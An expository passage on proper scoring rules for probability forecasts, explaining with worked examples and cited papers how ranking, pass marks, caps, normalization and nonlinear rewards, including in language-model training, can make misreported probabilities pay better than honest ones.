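# How rankings, pass marks, caps and normalization of a total score undo truthful probability estimates

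## Why does adding up proper scores keep every estimate honest?

A scoring rule is a function that takes a reported probability and the outcome, and gives a reward. Weather services, forecasting tournaments, economists who study beliefs and developers who train language models to state their confidence all use scoring rules, because nobody can mark a single 70% forecast of rain right or wrong when it allows for both outcomes. Most of these users collect many estimates, score each one and add up the scores. If the scoring rule is proper, a forecaster who wants the highest expected sum should report exactly what she believes on every question.

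A plain sum of proper scores rewards truthful estimates, but people rarely stop at the sum. They rank the totals, compare them with a pass mark, cap them, split a prize in proportion to them, or rescale them inside a training algorithm. Any of these steps can make a false report more rewarding than a true one.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximizes the expected score calculated from that belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define both terms with higher scores as better. Much of the newer literature, including Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), minimizes a penalty instead, which is equivalent apart from the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the meteorologist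 Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept, in 1956.

A scoring rule can seem reasonable without being proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened, and she believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. If she reports r, her expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises with r. She therefore expects 0.58 if she reports her true belief and 0.70 if she reports 1. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus makes the same point with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a chance of about 17% does better under this rule by reporting 5%.

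Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The quadratic score is 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't; it is the Brier score turned so that higher is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Here is how three reports fare under a belief of 0.7:

| Report | Quadratic, if it happens | Quadratic, if not | Quadratic, expected | Log, if it happens | Log, if not | Log, expected |
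|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | **0.79** | −0.36 | −1.20 | **−0.611** |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.765 |

The report of 0.9 gets the best score of the three if the event happens, and still loses on average. For the quadratic score the general proof takes one line of algebra. Write p for the belief. Then

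expected score = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains the report, and it vanishes when r = p. A misreport therefore worsens the expected score by the squared difference between r and p, which is 0.01 for reporting 0.6 and 0.04 for reporting 0.9, as in the table. Under the log score, a misreport worsens the expected score by p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The proof in Frongillo and Waggoner (2024) uses only the fact that this divergence is never negative and is zero only at the honest report.

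The two rules differ most near certainty. The quadratic score always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who moves her report from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points of log score if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

### Why the sum splits

Now let the forecaster report on m events at once, with beliefs p₁ to pₘ and reports r₁ to rₘ. Each estimate earns a component score S(rₖ, yₖ), and the total score is their sum. Its expectation is

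E[S(r₁, y₁) + … + S(rₘ, yₘ)] = E[S(r₁, y₁)] + … + E[S(rₘ, yₘ)].

The report rₖ appears in only one term on the right. Apart from rₖ, that term depends only on the belief pₖ, and because the rule is strictly proper, the term is maximized only at rₖ = pₖ. So the forecaster can choose each estimate separately, and the honest answer is always best. Gneiting and Raftery introduce the result with the word "clearly" and don't elaborate.

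A forecaster's expected total equals the sum of her expected scores on each event, even if the events are related, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations for any random quantities. Suppose two events each have a probability of 0.7, and she reports 0.7 for both under the quadratic score. Her total is 1.82 if both happen, 1.42 if one does and 1.02 if neither does. If the events are independent, these totals have probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the average is 1.58. If the two events are the same event under different names, both happen with probability 0.7 and neither happens with probability 0.3, so the average is again 1.58. Changing one of the reports to 0.9 lowers the average to 1.54 in both cases.

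Correlation does change the spread, raising the chance of the worst total from 9% to 30%. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a high average, but it can matter a great deal once the reward is a nonlinear function of the total.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to forecast the same question on several dates before the answer was known. The training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 pairs of event and date, so the scores were correlated to an extreme degree, with nearly four forecasts on average sharing a single outcome. The paper proves that the shortfall in the expected sum of scores can still be separated by date. Each date's shortfall has one part due to evidence the model failed to find and another due to reporting a probability other than the one its evidence supports. Honest reporting removes the second part, whatever the size of the first. A report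 is honest if it gives the probability supported by the evidence the model has on that date, so 0.4 in August and 0.8 in September can both be honest.

The argument assumes that each report affects only its own term in the sum and can be chosen freely. If a report could change an event, or the evidence available for a later estimate, it would affect more than one term. A constraint that links the reports could also undermine the argument, though some constraints are harmless. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a language model to give several candidate answers to a question, each with its own confidence. Where only one answer can be right, they withhold the reward if the confidences add up to more than 1. The true probabilities of mutually exclusive answers never add up to more than 1, so the constraint rules out only dishonest reports.

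Addition also buys something beyond an honest optimum. *Order-sensitivity* is the property that moving one report closer to the truth, with the others left where they are, always improves the expected score. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) shows that sums of suitable component scores have this property, and that a score which has it in the strict sense must be a sum. Other honest scores do exist. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation*, show that expected values, of which probabilities are a special case, admit "nonseparable" scores, meaning scores that no sum over the separate coordinates can express. One example for two events is the penalty

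(r₁ − y₁)² + (r₂ − y₂)² + (r₁ − y₁)(r₂ − y₂).

When proper scores are simply added, a mistake on one question gives no reason to misreport the probability for another. A penalty that combines two questions in another way can lack this property, even if honest reports on both minimize its expected value. Under one such penalty, if the second report is 0.2 too high, the best first report is 0.1 too low, because one error partly offsets the other. This matters for a forecaster or model that is still learning and still makes many mistakes.

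But a sum of scores on single events gives the forecaster no incentive to report how the events depend on each other. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) points out this limitation for multivariate forecasts in general. The forecaster in the example above reports 0.7 twice whether she thinks the two events are independent or identical. Anyone who wants to know which she believes must also ask her for the probability that both events happen.

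### What one can safely do to the total

Write T for the total score. Four operations leave the honest reports exactly where they were:

- Multiply T by a positive constant a, fixed in advance. E[aT] = aE[T], and a positive multiple has its maximum in the same place.
- Add a constant b. E[T + b] = E[T] + b, and b is the same for every report.
- Give each component a positive weight wₖ, fixed in advance. The expectation becomes the sum of the terms wₖE[S(rₖ, yₖ)], and honesty still maximizes each term.
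- Add any quantity h that does not depend on one's own reports. E[T + h] = E[T] + E[h], and no report of one's own can move E[h], even if h depends on the outcomes.

The same rule can appear with different numbers when its scores are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) write the quadratic rule so that a report of 70% earns 0.82 or 0.02, while the table above gives 0.91 or 0.51. Doubling the table's numbers and subtracting 1 gives theirs.

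An average is a sum with equal weights, so averaging proper scores also preserves the incentive to report each estimate honestly. The reward that Puri and colleagues use is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. For a given set of answers, the number correct doesn't depend on the stated confidences, so including it doesn't change the incentive to state them honestly. If an estimate has a weight of zero, the total is still proper but not strictly proper, because the forecaster can report any number for that estimate without affecting her total.

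The weights on the scores must be fixed before the outcome is known. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the lifetime of a question, and its FAQ gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can be settled early only if the answer is yes. If the average ran only up to the day of the answer, an early yes would give the first days more weight than a no would, and forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. Metaculus therefore counts each day after an early answer as a zero, which keeps each day's weight the same whatever the outcome.

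The fourth operation lets an organizer compare forecasters while preserving their incentive to report truthfully. The Peer score on Metaculus is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, times 100. The subtraction doesn't affect her incentive provided the others don't adjust their forecasts in response to hers. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, ensure this in their model by having everyone report at the same time. They also allow a forecaster to believe that her rivals know more than she does. Their reports may then be correlated with the outcome, but the argument still holds because her report has no influence on theirs.

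### A proper component, an improper reward

A proper component rule doesn't guarantee a proper final reward, because the forecaster responds to the final reward. The component rule can also be improper itself, as the naive rule is. Ye and colleagues note that even the log score is no longer exactly proper once a programmer sets a minimum for the probabilities.

The skill score, long used in meteorology, shows how normalization can reward a dishonest forecast. It takes the forecaster's average score, subtracts the score of a reference forecast (usually the historical frequency), and divides by the gap between a perfect score and the reference's score. Suppose the reference for a single day is a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster believes 70%, and the underlying rule is quadratic. An honest report earns a skill of 0.82 if it rains and −4.44 if it stays dry, so she expects −0.76. Copying the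 reference earns zero either way, so she does better by reporting 30%. This happens because the divisor depends on the outcome, at 0.49 after rain and 0.09 after a dry day. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, and they reject a claim published in 2004 that the Brier version is proper.

Similar steps between the total and the reward are common:

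- Contests pay for rank. Witkowski and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament that gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster", and Netflix's $1,000,000 prize for the best predictions of film ratings.
- Some tournaments divide a pool of money instead. Metaculus squares each positive total of Peer scores and pays out in proportion, a method it calls "essentially proper" when the independent questions are numerous enough.
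- Pass marks turn a total into all or nothing. Wu and co-authors, who design scoring rules to reward effort on several tasks, with the classroom in mind, study a threshold rule that pays the maximum or zero.
- Bounded budgets force a cut-off, and the same work also considers a sum of separate scores truncated to the range that the payer can afford.
- In reinforcement learning, the popular method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found to make models overconfident about yes-or-no outcomes.

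## Why does a nonlinear function of the total change the best report?

Suppose an organizer adds up proper scores into a total T and rewards the forecaster with g(T), where g is an increasing function. If g is linear, an extra point is worth the same in every outcome, so the forecaster still does best by reporting what she believes. If g is nonlinear, an extra point is worth more in some outcomes than in others. She can then raise her expected reward by changing her reported probabilities to gain points in outcomes where they are worth more and give them up where they are worth less.

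The derivation assumes that g is smooth, so it applies to squares, square roots, logarithms and exponentials. Rankings, pass marks and caps make the reward jump or bend sharply, so they need a separate analysis. Worked examples and proofs without a cited source are original to this reference.

### The tilted belief

Take one estimate out of many. The forecaster believes that the event has probability p and reports r, and R stands for the rest of her total, so T = S(r, y) + R. Her expected reward is

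p · E[g(S(r, 1) + R) | y = 1] + (1 − p) · E[g(S(r, 0) + R) | y = 0].

If a forecaster raises her reported probability r slightly, her score improves if the event happens and worsens if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, the gain is 2(1 − r) per unit of r and the loss is 2r. Under the log score, they are 1/r and 1/(1 − r). The ratio of gain to loss is (1 − r) to r in both cases. Every smooth, strictly proper rule has this ratio, because a forecaster who believes the probability is r must not expect to gain by reporting anything else.

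To turn a change in score into a change in reward, multiply it by the slope of g at the total where it occurs. The total may still be uncertain once y is known, so let w₁ be the expected slope g′(T) given that the event happens, and w₀ the expected slope given that it doesn't. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the expected gain and the expected loss cancel:

p(1 − r)w₁ = (1 − p)r·w₀.

Rearranging gives

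r = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

The right-hand side is the tilted belief, the true belief reweighted by how much a point of score is worth in each outcome. If a point is worth twice as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The tilted belief equals the true one only if w₁ = w₀.

Economists reached this formula by asking what happens when a forecaster doesn't value every extra dollar equally. In their version g is her utility function, and the organizer pays the plain score. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, prove it for a single event under any smooth proper rule. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, have the version for any number of outcomes: multiply each probability by the value of an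 extra dollar in that outcome, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The mathematics is the same whether the curve describes the forecaster's tastes or the organizer's payment formula, so their results carry over. (Rules designed for risk-averse forecasters come up later, among the repairs.)

### Which way the report moves

The simplest case is a single question with a belief of 0.7 and the quadratic score. The table shows what a forecaster can expect if the organizer pays the score itself, its square or its square root.

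| Report | Expected score | Expected square | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.866 |
| 0.65 | 0.788 | 0.639 | **0.884** |
| 0.7 | **0.790** | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.697 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.700 | **0.700** | 0.700 |

If the total is squared, the derivative of the expected square for a belief p and a report r is 4r(1 − r)(3p − 1 − r), so the best report is 3p − 1 whenever that lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 0.6 does best to report 0.8, and one who believes two thirds or more does best to report 1. Under the square root, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is about 0.653. At that report, the slope of the square root is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.66 if it doesn't, and putting those slopes into the formula returns 0.653.

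The square is convex, meaning that its slope rises with the total, so variance raises its expected value. The expected square of any quantity is exactly the square of its average plus its variance. Under the quadratic score, the two possible scores differ by 2r − 1, so the variance is p(1 − p)(2r − 1)². When p is 0.7, raising the report from 0.7 to 1 lowers the average score from 0.79 to 0.70, which reduces the square of the average by 0.134, but it raises the variance by 0.176, from 0.034 to 0.210. The square root is concave, meaning that its slope falls as the total rises, so variance lowers its expected value, and a report nearer to one half produces less variance.

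A concave reward can make it worthwhile to give up a large amount of expected score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and earns 100 times the quadratic score. Reporting 75% pays her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25, while reporting 50% pays 75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she prefers the certain 75.

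One might hope that a gentle curve would leave the honest report in place, but it doesn't. The expected score is flat at its peak, so a small misreport costs almost nothing, whereas the variance changes roughly in proportion to the misreport. Moving from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the average by 0.0001 and raises the variance by 0.0034. For a single quadratic score and a gentle curve, the misreport is approximately

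r − p ≈ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) · g″/g′,

with g″/g′, the curvature relative to the slope, taken at the average score. This gives 0.647 for the square root, close to the exact answer. The distortion is zero at a belief of one half and small near certainty.

The forecaster should exaggerate if g is convex and hedge if g is concave, provided that the scoring rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically and the rest of the total is independent of the event. Under these conditions, a report above one half earns a higher score if the event happens than if it doesn't. A convex g is steeper at the higher total, so w₁ exceeds w₀ and she should exaggerate. A concave g is flatter there, which reverses the inequality. For a single event, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a concave g never moves the report as far as one half, unless the belief is already there, and that a more risk-averse forecaster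 moves further towards it. Winkler and Murphy studied both cases in 1970 and, according to *Lossed in translation*, showed that risk aversion moves reports away from 0 and 1 and that risk seeking moves them closer.

Exponentiating a log score undoes the logarithm. The reward is then the probability given to what happened, as under the naive rule from the beginning, and the best report is certainty. Metaculus once used an exponential in a formula for dividing prize money. A weaker exponential also pushes reports toward certainty, but less strongly. If the reward is e^(cT), with c between 0 and 1, the best report on a single question multiplies the log-odds of the belief by 1/(1 − c). At c = ½, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.84. The concave exponential −e^(−T) halves the log-odds instead, which makes the best report 0.60.

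With more than two outcomes, hedging always shrinks the ratio between a larger probability and a smaller one, but it can push an individual probability past an equal share. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller take beliefs of 30%, 5% and 65%, the log score and the same concave exponential. The best report is proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, or about 35%, 14% and 51%. The first probability rises from below one third to above it.

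### Several solutions, some of them bad

The formula has r on both sides because the slopes depend on the total, which depends on the report. A best report inside the range must satisfy the formula, but a bad report can also satisfy it. In the example with squaring, a report of 0 satisfies the formula and is the worst report available.

Kothiyal and colleagues give an example in which the forecaster's belief is 0.5 and the reward is e^(2.5S), where S is the quadratic score. The honest report satisfies the formula, but it is a local minimum of the expected reward. The forecaster does best by reporting either 0.14 or 0.86, which gives an expected reward of about 6.76, compared with 6.52 for reporting 0.5. If the exponent were 2S or less, 0.5 would still be the best report. So a convex reward can make two opposite reports equally good for the same belief, and someone who sees only the report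 can't recover the belief from it.

A concave reward doesn't cause this trouble. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, prove that a broad class of risk-averse agents has exactly one best report under any continuous, strictly proper rule. In their proof, the pairs of scores a forecaster can obtain form a curve that bulges outwards, and her highest attainable indifference curve touches it at a single point.

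The same idea extends to totals. If g is increasing and concave, two different sets of reports can't tie for best. If they did, scores halfway between theirs would be at least as good. But on any question where the two sets differ, some report scores higher than the halfway score in both outcomes, so neither set could have been best. A similar argument shows that if g is concave and the formula holds for every estimate at once, the reports are optimal.

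### How one question affects another

A curved reward removes the separation between questions that a plain sum provides, because the slope depends on the whole total.

This happens even if the other scores are already known. Suppose the forecaster again believes 0.7 and has already scored c on another question, which has closed. Under the square of the total, her best report on the open question is 1 if c is 0, about 0.80 if c is 0.5, and about 0.76 if c is 1. Under the square root, her best reports for the same values of c are 0.65, 0.67 and 0.68, although her evidence about the open question is the same in every case.

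A known score has the same effect as a constant added to the scoring rule. Adding a constant doesn't change the best report when the organizer pays the total itself, but it can when the organizer pays a nonlinear function of the total. For example, two organizers who both use the quadratic score and pay the square root of the total will get different reports if one starts the scale at 1 instead of 0. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that exponential utility makes the best report insensitive to added constants, while power functions such as the square root make it insensitive to multiplication by a constant. Liu and Saona note that, among strictly risk-averse expected-utility preferences, only the exponential makes the report insensitive to added constants. Subtracting the average score of a forecaster's rivals can also change the best report, because their scores now affect the slope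 of the function at the forecaster's total.

When the reward is an exponential of the total, other scores leave the best report on an event unchanged only if they are known or independent of that event. Suppose a forecaster reports on events A and B under the log score, and her reward is the exponential of her total. She believes that both will happen with probability 40%, only B with probability 30%, and neither with probability 30%. Her reward is the product of the two probabilities she gave to what happened. The expected product is linear in each report, so it is highest when each report is 0% or 100% and the two together match the most likely combination. She therefore reports 100% for both events, although she believes A has a probability of only 40%.

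Dependence between events can also reverse the direction in which a concave reward usually shifts reports. Suppose the organizer pays the square root of the sum of two quadratic scores. The forecaster reported 0.1 for event B some time ago and can't change it. She has since learned that B will happen exactly if A does, and she now gives A a probability of 0.7. B earns her only 0.19 if A happens, but 0.99 if it doesn't. An extra point of score therefore adds more to her reward if A happens, and her best report for A is about 0.73. She exaggerates A's probability to insure herself against the low score that her earlier report on B would earn.

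Experimental economists call this problem hedging across tasks, where hedging means any insurance against another payoff, whichever way it moves the report. Many laboratory games pay people for their decisions and also for accurate beliefs about what other players will do. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) tested for hedging in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, using a two-player game in sessions of ten. The first mover could take a safe payoff of 10 or cooperate, which paid 14 if the second mover also cooperated and 7 otherwise. Participants also guessed how many of the other nine had cooperated as second movers, and an accurate guess paid up to 15. A first mover who cooperated could insure herself by guessing low, because the guess would then earn more when her trust turned out badly. One group received both payments, while the other received only one, picked at random, which removed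 the reason to insure.

The two groups behaved alike. A further experiment, presented as a financial investment, also found no hedging. In the published version, though, Blanco and colleagues report that many subjects do hedge if the opportunity is transparent and the incentive is strong. The tilted belief describes which report pays best, but people may not notice that it pays best or may not bother to give it. A training algorithm that adjusts reports in whatever direction increases the reward can move toward that report without first identifying the opportunity to hedge.

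### The exception for a single question

It would be wrong to conclude that every nonlinear function of a proper score is improper. Take one yes-or-no question, the quadratic score S, and the reward

g(S) = ln(1 − √(1 − S)).

If the event happens, S = 1 − (1 − r)², so √(1 − S) = 1 − r and the reward is ln r. If it doesn't, S = 1 − r² and the reward is ln(1 − r). The transformation turns the quadratic score into the log score, which is strictly proper.

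This is possible because, on a yes-or-no question, both scores depend only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so each is a function of the other. The same is true of any rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically. The slope of this g is 1/(2u(1 − u)), where u = √(1 − S). At any report r, u is 1 − r if the event happens and r if it doesn't. Swapping u with 1 − u doesn't change the slope, so w₁ always equals w₀ and the tilted belief equals the forecaster's actual belief. The function is concave for scores below 0.75 and convex above, and the two scores that a report can earn lie on opposite sides of 0.75, or both equal 0.75 if the report is one half.

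The trick fails with as few as three outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden cite the classical result that the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. If the first outcome occurs, reports of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) earn the same log score, but they earn 0.68 and 0.76 under Neyman and Roughgarden's version of the quadratic rule. No function of the quadratic score can give the log score here, since it would have to map 0.68 and 0.76 to the same number.

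It also fails with two yes-or-no questions if one applies the function to their average. Suppose that two independent events each have a probability of 0.7, and the forecaster gives the same report r for both. Her expected reward is

0.49 ln r + 0.09 ln(1 − r) + 0.42 ln(1 − √(½ − r + r²)),

where the last term covers the case in which exactly one event happens. The best common report is about 0.716, so roughly 0.72. At the honest report, the slope of g is 2.38 if both events happen or neither does, but only 2.01 if one does. Each event is more likely to have company when it happens than when it doesn't, so on average a point is worth 2.27 if it happens and 2.12 if it doesn't.

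The forecaster gains only about 0.0005 in expected reward by misreporting here, but the example shows that a transformation that keeps honesty optimal on a single question may not do so when applied to a total. Applying the function to each score before adding them would instead give a sum of log scores, under which honesty is best on both questions.

### Why only a linear function is safe

Suppose now that the rest of the total is a known number c, such as the score from a question that has closed, and that c could be anywhere in some interval. The organizer wants honesty to be best for every belief p strictly between 0 and 1 and for every such c. The component rule is smooth and strictly proper, and g is smooth and increasing. By the formula for the tilted belief, honesty then requires equal slopes at the two totals that can occur:

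g′(c + S(p, 1)) = g′(c + S(p, 0)).

With a single question c is fixed, and the equation links each total that can follow a "yes" to just one that can follow a "no". The logarithmic transformation meets this demand because its slopes match in pairs. If c can vary, each total has many partners. Under the quadratic score, for instance, all of these cases give a total of 1.34 if the event happens:

| Belief | Score already earned (c) | Total if the event happens | Total if it doesn't |
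|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5000 | 1.34 | 1.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.4625 | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.4300 | 1.34 | 0.94 |

The slope of g must therefore be the same at totals of 1.34, 1.14, 1.04 and 0.94, and at every total in between, because p and c can vary continuously.

The general proof repeats this step. For any p and any c inside the interval, let x be the total if the event happens. Raising p slightly and lowering c by just enough to keep that total at x reduces the total if the event doesn't happen, because this second total is x minus the gap S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), which widens as p rises. Lowering p and raising c to match increases it. The slope of g at this second total must equal g′(x) throughout, so the slope is constant on a stretch around the second total's starting value.

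The totals that can follow a "no" form an interval, and each point in it lies inside a stretch where g has constant slope, so the slope is the same throughout the interval. At each total that can follow a "yes", g has the same slope as at the corresponding "no" total. Therefore g has the same slope over the whole range of possible totals, and its graph is a straight line.

The proof relies on varying c, the rest of the total, so it doesn't apply if c can take only one value or a few isolated ones. In that case, a function such as ln(1 − √(1 − S)) can still make the truthful report the best one for a single yes-or-no question.

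## What happens when only the highest total wins?

In a winner-take-all contest, the forecaster with the highest total wins the prize, and one who finishes a hundredth of a point behind gets nothing. A forecaster who wants to win should therefore report the probabilities that give her the best chance of coming first, and these can be far from what she believes.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report truthfully under the quadratic score, the first earns 0.96 and the second 0.99 if the event happens, while the first earns 0.36 and the second 0.19 if it doesn't. The first forecaster therefore wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which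 she believes has a probability of 0.8.

Reporting 0.95 lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to 0.8175, but it quadruples her chance of winning. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule wouldn't help. Under every such rule, a higher report scores more if the event happens and less if it doesn't, so the same forecaster wins.

The rival can reason in the same way. If she reports her true belief of 0.9 against a report of 0.95, she wins only if the event fails, which she thinks has a chance of 0.1, so she should go above 0.95 herself. This continues until both report 1. If a coin flip settles ties, each then wins half the time. Neither wants to go lower, because a lower report would win only if the event failed. The organizer then can't tell from the reports what either forecaster believed.

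The same problem can occur with any number of forecasters and events. Witkowski and colleagues show this by extending the two-person, one-question example so that everyone agrees on all the events except one, which then decides the contest.

### When the score matters too

Many forecasters want both to be accurate and to beat their colleagues. Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled this in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). In their model, two forecasters each report a probability for one event, and each values a combination of her proper score and a bonus for outscoring the other. The paper shows that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. It studies both her best response to a truthful rival and the equilibrium, in which each forecaster's report is the best response to the other's strategy.

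A version with numbers shows how the two motives trade off. Suppose that each forecaster earns a quadratic score and the better one gets a bonus of 0.12 points. Each forecaster's belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and both are well calibrated, so the events to which they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Their evidence is independent once the outcome is given. If the event happens, a truthful rival's report is below r with probability (r² − 0.04)/0.6. If it doesn't, the rival's report is above r with probability ((1 − r)² − 0.04)/0.6. A forecaster with belief p who reports r, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, therefore wins with probability

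[p·r² + (1 − p)(1 − r)² − 0.04] / 0.6.

Her misreport costs (r − p)² in expected score, as before. Weighing that cost against 0.12 times the chance of winning gives, for beliefs between 0.3 and 0.7,

r − ½ = 1.5(p − ½).

She reports a probability 1.5 times as far from 0.5 as the one she believes. If she believes 0.7, she reports 0.8, which raises her chance of winning from 55% to 70% but lowers her expected score by 0.01 points. If she cared only about winning, she would report at least 0.8 for every belief above 0.5.

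The rival will probably exaggerate too. Suppose both forecasters multiply their belief's distance from one half by the same number k. This is an equilibrium if k² − k = 0.4, so k is about 1.31 and a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.76. Each exaggerates less than they would against a truthful rival, because exaggerated reports are more spread out and raising a report slightly overtakes fewer of them. Neither forecaster gains from exaggerating. With a belief of 0.7, each is back to a 55% chance of winning and loses about 0.004 points of expected score.

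A reader can correct these forecasts by dividing their distance from one half by 1.31, which turns 0.76 back into 0.70. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how a decision maker can revise competitive reports in this way and remain well calibrated. The forecasters know exactly how likely the events are and misstate it on purpose, but a decision maker who takes their reports at face value will think they are overconfident, since in the example only 70% of the events reported at 76% happen.

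A real reader may not be able to make this correction. She must know how much each forecaster values winning, because the factor of 1.31 depends on the size of the bonus. Different beliefs must also lead to different reports. When winning is all that matters and everyone with a belief above one half reports the same high number, a reader can tell only whether a forecaster's belief was above or below one half.

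### A crowd of rivals

With many questions and many rivals, a point of score is worth the chance that it carries a forecaster past the best rival total. For someone who expects to finish below the winner, that chance usually grows as her total rises, so the reward behaves like a convex function and she should exaggerate. (Someone already well ahead may do better to hedge.)

Contests to predict a number, such as next year's economic growth, add another reason to misreport. Suppose three people know only that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The honest estimate of its average is 0.5, and if all three report it, each wins a third of the time. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one of them can win nearly half the time by reporting slightly less than 0.5, because she then wins whenever the quantity is lower than her report. Moving away from the others' estimate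 improves her chance of winning even though she has learned nothing new about the quantity.

Economists know this as a location game, after Harold Hotelling's model of 1929, in which competitors choose positions along a line and each serves the customers nearest to her. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, added private information to it. In their model a very large number of forecasters share some public information about a quantity, each also receives a private signal, and the forecast closest to the truth wins. With so many competitors, a forecaster wins only if she is exactly right, and she then shares the prize with everyone else who is exactly right. Her expected prize is therefore

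(probability that her forecast is exactly right) / (density of rivals who would be right with her).

The numerator is highest at her honest estimate and flat at that peak, so a small move away barely lowers it. The denominator falls steadily as she moves away from the public estimate, because rivals who use the public information cluster there. A small move from her honest estimate toward her private signal therefore raises the ratio.

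The size of the move depends on how much the two kinds of information are worth. Write ν for the precision of the public information and τ for the precision of a private signal, where precision is one divided by the variance. An honest forecaster gives her private signal a weight of τ/(τ + ν) and the public estimate the rest. In the contest's equilibrium, Ottaviani and Sørensen find a larger weight on the signal:

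C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

Suppose the public estimate of growth is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 3%. The formula gives her private evidence a weight of 0.618, so her contest forecast is about 3.24%. If all her rivals were honest, she would report 4%, ignoring the public estimate. But her rivals exaggerate too, which leaves fewer of them near the public estimate and gives her less reason to move away from it, as in the duel over a single event.

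Forecasters report honestly in this model if there is no public information. Rivals' forecasts then scatter around the truth in the same way wherever the truth lies, so no part of the range is less crowded than another, and a forecaster gains nothing by moving away from her honest estimate. *Forecasting and rank-order contests* (2005), by the same two economists, has a similar result for a perfectly symmetric setting with no prior information. The condition is very restrictive, because forecasters of growth, elections or basketball games all read the same news, which makes their honest forecasts cluster.

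When there is prior information, the prize structure affects how far apart the forecasts are. In the paper's simulations of winner-take-all contests, forecasts move further apart as the number of forecasters grows. If the organizer instead punishes only the worst forecaster, forecasts move closer together as that number grows, and become extremely conservative as it approaches infinity. The incentive to stand out also gets stronger as more of the money goes to the top, which makes the prize structure more convex.

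Professional forecasters seem to exaggerate, though the evidence is mixed. Readers shouldn't be able to predict from an honest forecast whether it is too high or too low. But if forecasters overweight their private signals, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of company earnings forecasts that find this pattern. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, review more such studies. They also review one on analysts' recommendations that points toward herding, meaning that analysts stay too close to the consensus. Michael Keane and David Runkle have questioned whether biases in forecasts are statistically significant, because a surprise in the economy affects all forecasters at once, so their errors aren't independent.

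Even clear evidence of exaggeration wouldn't prove that contests cause it. Analysts who know they are talented may exaggerate to show it, since better informed people have more reason to depart from the consensus. But in the model of Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster who wants the market to think her private information is good does the opposite, moving her forecast toward the public estimate. If she also competes for a prize, the two distortions cancel only when the two incentives are balanced exactly.

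### Why a better formula for the winner can't fix it

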